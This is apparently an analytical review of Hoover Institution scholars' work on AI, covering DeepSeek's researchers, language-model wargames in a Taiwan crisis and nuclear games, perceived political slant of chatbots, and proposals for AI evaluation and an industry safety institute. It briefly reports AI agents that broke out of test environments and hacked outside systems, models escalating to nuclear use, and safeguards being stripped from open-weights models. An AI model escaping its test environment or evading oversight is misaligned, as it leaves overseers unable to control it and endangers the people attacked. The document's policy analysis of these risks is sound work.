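Zegart and Johnston also argued, using OpenAI as a comparison, that many of DeepSeek's researchers were "more academically established" than press accounts suggested. Their own figures support this only modestly. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, against 338 for the authors listed on OpenAI's o1 release. DeepSeek was one point ahead on the h-index, which measures how many well-cited papers someone has. It was clearly ahead on citations only for the 31 people who had worked on all five papers, whose median was 501. A fair test would compare them with a core team at OpenAI.

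Johnston and Zegart extended the study in June 2026 to seven papers and 356 authors. The Hoover Institution reported that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5 percent) had only been at Chinese institutions, so the main result held. But the share of authors with known affiliations fell from 90 percent to 76 percent. In 2025, 14 of the 28 core team members with known affiliations had never worked outside China, compared with 10 of 31 a year later. This drop is hard to explain because anyone who wrote all seven papers must also have written the first five. Either several core team members took foreign posts within the year or, more likely, the records or the counting method changed.

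### Language models in a Taiwan crisis

Schneider worked with computer scientists and other security scholars at Stanford on an experiment that compared language models with human experts. For *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds played a wargame in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) played the same game separately, 80 times for each version of the setup. The researchers told each model to simulate a team of human players with realistic backgrounds, and usually to write out the team's discussion before deciding.

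The players advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, the players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they decided what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how hostile China was.

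GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts less closely by this measure. All three were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when given the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

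The models wrote poor discussions in which the imaginary players rarely disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony." Instructions that described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. This may be the most useful result for military planners, because someone who ran a thousand such games would mostly learn one model's habits rather than the range of choices a thousand people would make.

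These results come from three models that are now long out of date, and later tests have used better ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of them chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won 75 percent of the games with a time limit, where it escalated much further.

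Another test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, about half of which asked how far a country should escalate. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of those answers, and no model chose actual use in more than 2 percent. When the researchers repeated each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions.

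The rules of the games may explain much of the gap. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis. When League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. The two analysts ran only a few games of each kind and do not think they have settled the question. Still, Payne's games all ended with a winner, whereas Jensen's models were answering questions and had nothing to win.

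Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2024 experiment, which compared models with 48 human teams. The three newer tests had no human players, so they don't show whether newer models choose more like experts than GPT-4 did. Schneider later told Politico that AI seems to understand escalation "but not de-escalation," according to The Decoder. Her 2024 results were more mixed, since all three models were more likely than the experts to tell crews not to shoot first.

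### Political slant, as readers see it

Grimmer and Hall joined Sean Westwood of Dartmouth to study how Americans perceive the political slant of chatbots. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each, about answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. They compared answers side by side without knowing which models had written them.

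Harrison (2025) reported for Stanford's business school, in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a larger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The second largest was that of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

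The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. People saw less slant in the new answers, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. This part of the study is an experiment, while the ranking of companies is a survey of opinion.

An answer can seem slanted without being wrong. On the death penalty, a model from Alibaba favored abolition because it "promotes fairness," and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw this as left-leaning, which seems reasonable, but they were judging the answer's priorities rather than its accuracy. An accurate answer can also look biased to someone who dislikes the facts. Hall acknowledged this problem and told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea." The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, so a company that trained its models to please these raters might make them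 hedge more without making them more accurate.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could classify news articles already labeled by political leaning. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. These are mistakes if the original labels are right. But they concern how models judge other people's writing, so they neither confirm nor refute what Westwood's respondents saw in the models' own answers.

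### What counts as a technological surprise

Langan-Riekhof and Lin published *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* for the Tech Futures Lab in May 2026. They offer expert judgment rather than new data. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development involving technology that unexpectedly overturns "core planning assumptions," changes a strategic field and therefore requires a major response.

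They reached this definition by reviewing famous surprises, including Pearl Harbor, Sputnik and the September 11 attacks, and asking what made them strategic. They then sorted technological surprises by when they arise in a technology's life. Sometimes a technology arrives early, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected it. Sometimes people find a new use for something familiar, as Ukrainian soldiers did with hobby drones. Sometimes the important effects take decades to appear, as they did with the printing press.

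The definition has a weakness that Langan-Riekhof and Lin partly concede. If a surprise is strategic only when it calls for a major response, politicians can partly decide which surprises count. A bigger problem is that they looked mainly at events that did surprise people, so they cannot say how often similar warning signs appeared and no such event followed. The paper is therefore useful to planners as a checklist but not as a method of prediction, and Langan-Riekhof and Lin call the framework provisional.

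Their example is DeepSeek's R1. They argue that it shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in papers, patents and business activity. Officials did not talk to these researchers often enough. Outside observers had also assumed that better AI always needs better chips. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, so its engineers wrote software that made the most of the ones they had. To catch such developments earlier, Langan-Riekhof and Lin recommend exercises in which scientists work under a rival's constraints, and an official devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view.

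This account is plausible, but it also suits Hoover, whose technology program exists to bring officials and researchers together. Langan-Riekhof and Lin present no interviews with officials to show that a lack of contact was the main cause. They also note that leaders sometimes ignore experts' warnings because they don't fit the leaders' agenda. If that happened with DeepSeek, more briefings would not have helped much.

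## What Hoover scholars argue about AI, and how it fits the mission

Hoover has no single policy on AI. Its fellows publish under their own names and disagree about how much governments should do, as two papers written by senior fellows in June 2026 show. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, proposes arms control between the United States and China. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that anyone could enforce it. Ferguson's paper includes a note that it reflects his views, not Hoover's.

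However, Hoover chooses which work to promote. In December 2026 it announced a paper by Philip Zelikow, saying he wrote it "on behalf of a Hoover team" (*New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*). Readers could fairly take that paper as closer to an official view than the other two.

### Rice on regulating too soon

In December 2023, a few weeks after the first edition of SETR came out, Rice asked reporters what kind of world people would live in if an authoritarian regime such as China won the technology race. She wanted the United States and its allies to lead. Axios reported that she accepted a role for regulation but warned against regulating too soon and limiting technologies that adversaries would not limit.

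Rice's argument is strongest against rules that would slow AI development, such as a cap on computing power. It is weaker against rules that require companies to report accidents or let outsiders test their models, because such rules need not slow development much. Rice also has a financial tie to the industry. Her biography in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists her as a director of the AI company C3.ai, whose founder advises the review.

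She was still urging speed in February 2025, when she told senators at the launch of SETR's second edition that "running fast and running hard" was the best way to protect the country's economy and security. She added that people should understand technologies before deciding what policies they need. Zegart told the same audience that SETR wanted to help officials anticipate "the opportunities, not just the risks."

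Between those two events, Rice helped edit *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection of 12 essays on AI and democracy published in September 2024. One of the other four editors was Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Lohr writes in *Rethinking ‘Checks and Balances’ for the A.I. Age* that the contributors were liberals and conservatives from several disciplines. They included Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. Stanford and the Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that promotes a more human-centered internet, provided money and staff time.

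John Cochrane, a Hoover economist, argued in his essay against pre-emptive regulation of AI. His view was close to Rice's warning of the year before, though her part in the collection does not mean that she agreed with him or any other contributor.

### A defense agenda

Cochrane's position leaves a gap, because a government that does not regulate in advance still has to know when a danger has become serious. Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Schmidt and Jason Matheny tried to fill that gap in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). Cuéllar heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Matheny heads the RAND Corporation.

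The essay came out of the Hoover Workshops on Urgent Security Choices, a series led by Zelikow that brings together veteran crisis managers and strategists. The four authors showed drafts to officials from several governments and to leading AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, read the draft more than once.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow divided the national security agenda for AI into three "buckets":

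- Military uses of AI, such as finding targets. The essay leaves these to others.
- The safety of private AI products, which becomes a security matter when a product could help someone kill thousands of people.
- What hostile governments and other enemies could do with frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. They might design their own models and train them on data that no company has.

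Companies have little reason to study what enemies might build, since the work earns no profit and requires secret intelligence. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want governments to do it, with the companies' help. Evaluators would push the best models to do what an enemy might train them to do. Sometimes they would build models designed to cause harm, much as scientists grow dangerous viruses to develop vaccines. Thieves could copy such a model, just as a virus can escape from a laboratory. Zelikow and colleagues accept this risk and want the government to regulate the evaluation work as strictly as research on the most dangerous germs.

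They take no position on how soon AI might exceed human abilities in every area. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that his group did not know who was right about whether such a system might escape human control, and that a rational government would therefore study the threat and prepare for it. That is sensible, but uncertainty could justify almost any amount of preparation, and the essay doesn't estimate what this program would cost.

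For ordinary commercial models, Zelikow and colleagues propose starting with voluntary guidance. The British and American governments' new AI safety institutes would publish advice on good practice, and technical standards would follow. The advice would carry some weight even without a new law, because courts often look to expert analyses and industry standards when deciding whether a company behaved reasonably. A company that followed the guidance could gain some protection from lawsuits, and one that sold a product after an institute had found catastrophic risks might face ruinous damages. The plan's weakness is that courts mostly act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe.

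The authors are stricter about open-weights models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove such a model's safeguards or retrain it on virology papers, and the company that released it can't see them do this or recall the model. The authors want independent evaluation before release, including tests with the safeguards removed. Without one, they think the default should be not to release a frontier model's weights.

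They note in their opening pages that the best open-weights model in the world might already be Chinese. This is a problem for the proposal because an American presumption would not stop China from publishing models. They concede that restrictions can only slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and argue that this makes government defenses more necessary.

The plan also calls for international cooperation, which the Hoover Institution described as three circles. A small group of allies, starting with Britain and the United States, would do the secret work. A larger group of countries that supply chips and other essentials, which China could join, would agree on safety rules. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone.

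When the Hoover Institution asked how this fit with the views of Cochrane and the techno-optimist Marc Andreessen, Zelikow replied that his group had not called for mandates to ban research. Governments had not banned work on nuclear fission either, he said, but they had to stay at the forefront of it. His answer is fair about research but less complete about publication, because a presumption against releasing model weights is a precautionary limit even if no law enforces it.

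### Arms control, realism and testing

Zelikow's plan assumes continued competition with China, whereas Ferguson wants to reduce it. Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and compares them with the nuclear rivalry that led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, which he thinks would also ease the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

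Zelikow and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt such an approach. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, in 1963, and only after their worst confrontation, the Cuban missile crisis, had passed. In AI, companies also hold the capabilities that governments would be promising to limit. These are good reasons to expect slow negotiations, but also to start early if the alternative is to wait for a similar crisis.

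Koonin is even more skeptical. He accepts regulation of how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which he considers feasible and already under way, but he sees three obstacles to regulating the development of more capable models. First, inspectors have little to inspect, because software leaves no trace like that of a uranium plant. Second, countries tend to break agreements that require them to give up an advantage, as they have with limits on greenhouse gases. Third, AI brings so many benefits, in medicine for example, that voters would not accept restraint for long. He also expects little from mandatory safety tests before release, because the risks are so varied and the technology changes so fast. He would rather make society more resilient and require some openness and accountability from whoever leads the field.

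The argument about inspection is the most important of these and the most open to challenge. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers, where the training looks to an outsider just like weather forecasting. Today's frontier models are much larger, and training them takes huge data centers and advanced chips. Zelikow and colleagues point out that six countries dominate the supply of that hardware outside China. Governments could therefore probably monitor the biggest projects better than Koonin suggests, although they would still miss smaller models and stolen copies.

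Zegart has criticized heavy-handed regulation and fear-driven debate about technology, but takes the risks of AI seriously. In an October 2026 podcast with Colin Kahl, the director of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she discussed why frontier models need independent testing. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they also discussed what a hack that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed about the concentration of power in companies. Zegart worries that private firms, rather than governments, now have the expertise, which could leave the country open to a technological Pearl Harbor.

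The two positions are compatible. Someone who thinks the debate lacks evidence has good reason to want tests, provided the testers do not work for the company whose model they are judging. Zegart supports testing and so differs somewhat from Koonin, who expects less from it.

Other Hoover fellows approach AI through free speech and consumer protection. In July 2026, Hoover and the State Department brought foreign officials and diplomats together with AI companies. Sarah Shirazyan, a research fellow who works on free expression, opened the meeting. Hoover reported that participants discussed how law could support innovation and how AI could help protect people from fraud and children from online dangers.

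### From government guidance to an industry institute

Zelikow returned to the subject on December 2, 2026, with *Charting a Course through the Storm*, an agenda for 2027. It begins, "The policy is not keeping up with the technology." He drew on months of work at Stanford and in Washington, including private workshops with leading companies, the governments most involved, and outside experts.

His main concern is public trust. According to the Hoover Institution, he argues that the country cannot wait for a formal federal regulatory system to rebuild that trust. He wants the private sector to sponsor an independent nonprofit institute that would quickly pool the best engineering practices and share standards as they develop.

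The institute would have to cover the whole system, not just a few developers. Zelikow explains why by separating "vertical" hazards, which come from future rogue models, from "horizontal" dangers, which companies and governments already struggle with, especially in cyberspace. A laboratory can test its newest model for signs that it might escape control, but that does little for a hospital or power company whose attackers are using last year's model. Those organizations need to learn quickly what others have seen and how they fixed it.

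Zelikow also asks the government to act as it would in a crisis, using powers and money it already has. It could be more open about how it reviews models before release. Ferguson describes the June 2026 executive order under which some companies may submit powerful models for a voluntary federal review 30 days before releasing them. The government could also create a joint warning center that combines foreign intelligence with domestic information, and strengthen its own part of the work.

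The proposals in both of Zelikow's reports rely on private expertise and existing powers, and don't depend on Congress acting. In 2024 he and his coauthors expected the government safety institutes to write the first guidance, but he now wants an industry-sponsored institute to develop the standards. He has also shifted his emphasis from surprises that an enemy might prepare in secret to attacks that are already happening.

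Part of the reason may be that the government's capacity grew so little. The 2024 essay called for a "massive public effort" to build it. By June 2026, Ferguson put the budget of the renamed American safety institute at $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher. Other agencies may have spent more on classified work. Still, someone who had hoped for a strong government tester in 2024 had reason to look for an alternative two years later.

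The workshops may also have had an influence. Companies took part, and the resulting report gives industry the leading role in sponsoring the new institute. It made sense to invite them, since people who build these systems know things that outsiders do not. But the meetings were private, so readers can't tell which ideas came from the companies or whether anyone there argued for binding rules.

### Would the standards have any force?

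A company could join the institute, praise its standards and ignore them when a competitor was about to release a better model. In 2024, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicted a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, made a similar argument in September 2026, after reports that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he called voluntary commitments a start but argued that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

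Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, share Zelikow's worry about trust but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that only swift action by Congress can restore that trust. By contrast, a writer in City Journal calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures.

Zelikow answers that the institute would be independent of its sponsors and would work alongside a government that was also moving fast. Speed is an advantage, since an institute can revise its advice far more easily than Congress can amend a law. Independence is harder to judge in advance, because it would depend on who appoints the board and whether a sponsor can withdraw its money after an unfavorable report.

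Some historical evidence supports each side. Ferguson recalls that certificates from Underwriters Laboratories, a private safety organization, became almost compulsory because building codes, insurers and retailers adopted them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute. But the utilities also answered to a federal regulator with power over their licenses, and AI developers have no equivalent.

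Ferguson quotes his Hoover colleague Andrew Hall, who says this kind of system works when it has independent experts, broad membership, consequences for companies that stay out, and an outside authority such as a regulator, an insurer or a court. Zelikow's institute promises the first two. A nonprofit cannot supply the other two by itself, so insurers would have to demand compliance, courts would have to treat the standards as a measure of reasonable care, or the government would have to step in.

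Government backing could take the form of a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar. The kind of institute Zelikow wants could start work before such a system exists and join it later. The risk is that companies would cite the institute as a reason not to go further.

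### Free enterprise and the defense of the country

Zelikow's program easily fits the part of Hoover's mission that concerns preventing war. Hoover scholars spent decades studying nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, and the program can be seen as extending that kind of work to AI. It also need not conflict with a belief in limited government, since few who hold that belief think private companies should handle national defense alone.

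The program would nevertheless require the government to do a lot. Zelikow and colleagues explain that under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over industry for defense purposes, the government could claim energy, chips and software, and even commandeer production from Nvidia. They discuss long-term contracts, limits on how far favored companies could expand into related businesses, and duties to serve customers, like those once placed on railroads. The four authors think it more practical to clear the way for a few projects tied to defense than to make it easier for everyone to build data centers, as a free-market economist probably would.

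In reply, they reject heavy reliance on nationalization or "blunt coercion" and say the public has a compelling interest in a competitive private sector. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that earlier partnerships between government and business had built the American aerospace and telephone industries. The telephone example is less reassuring than he suggests, because that partnership also left AT&T with a near monopoly for most of the twentieth century. The essay itself says that frontier AI may be a "natural oligopoly." If the government depends on a few frontier AI companies, it will find it hard to let any of them fail.

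According to the essay's biographical notes, two of its authors also had ties to the AI business, Schmidt through Google and Cuéllar as a board member of Inflection AI. These ties are a reason to look closely at the parts of the plan that would give AI companies public money or privileges, but they don't discredit the plan.

Herbert Hoover held that Washington should act only where others cannot. The case for government evaluators is strong even by that standard, because private companies cannot assess secret foreign weapons. The case for steering capital and chips to chosen firms is weaker, since investors were already spending enormous sums on AI without government direction.

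The industry institute of 2026 seems to fit the founder's principles better, because private organizations would act before Washington did. But Zelikow defends it mainly because formal regulation would take too long, a reason that leaves room for federal rules later.
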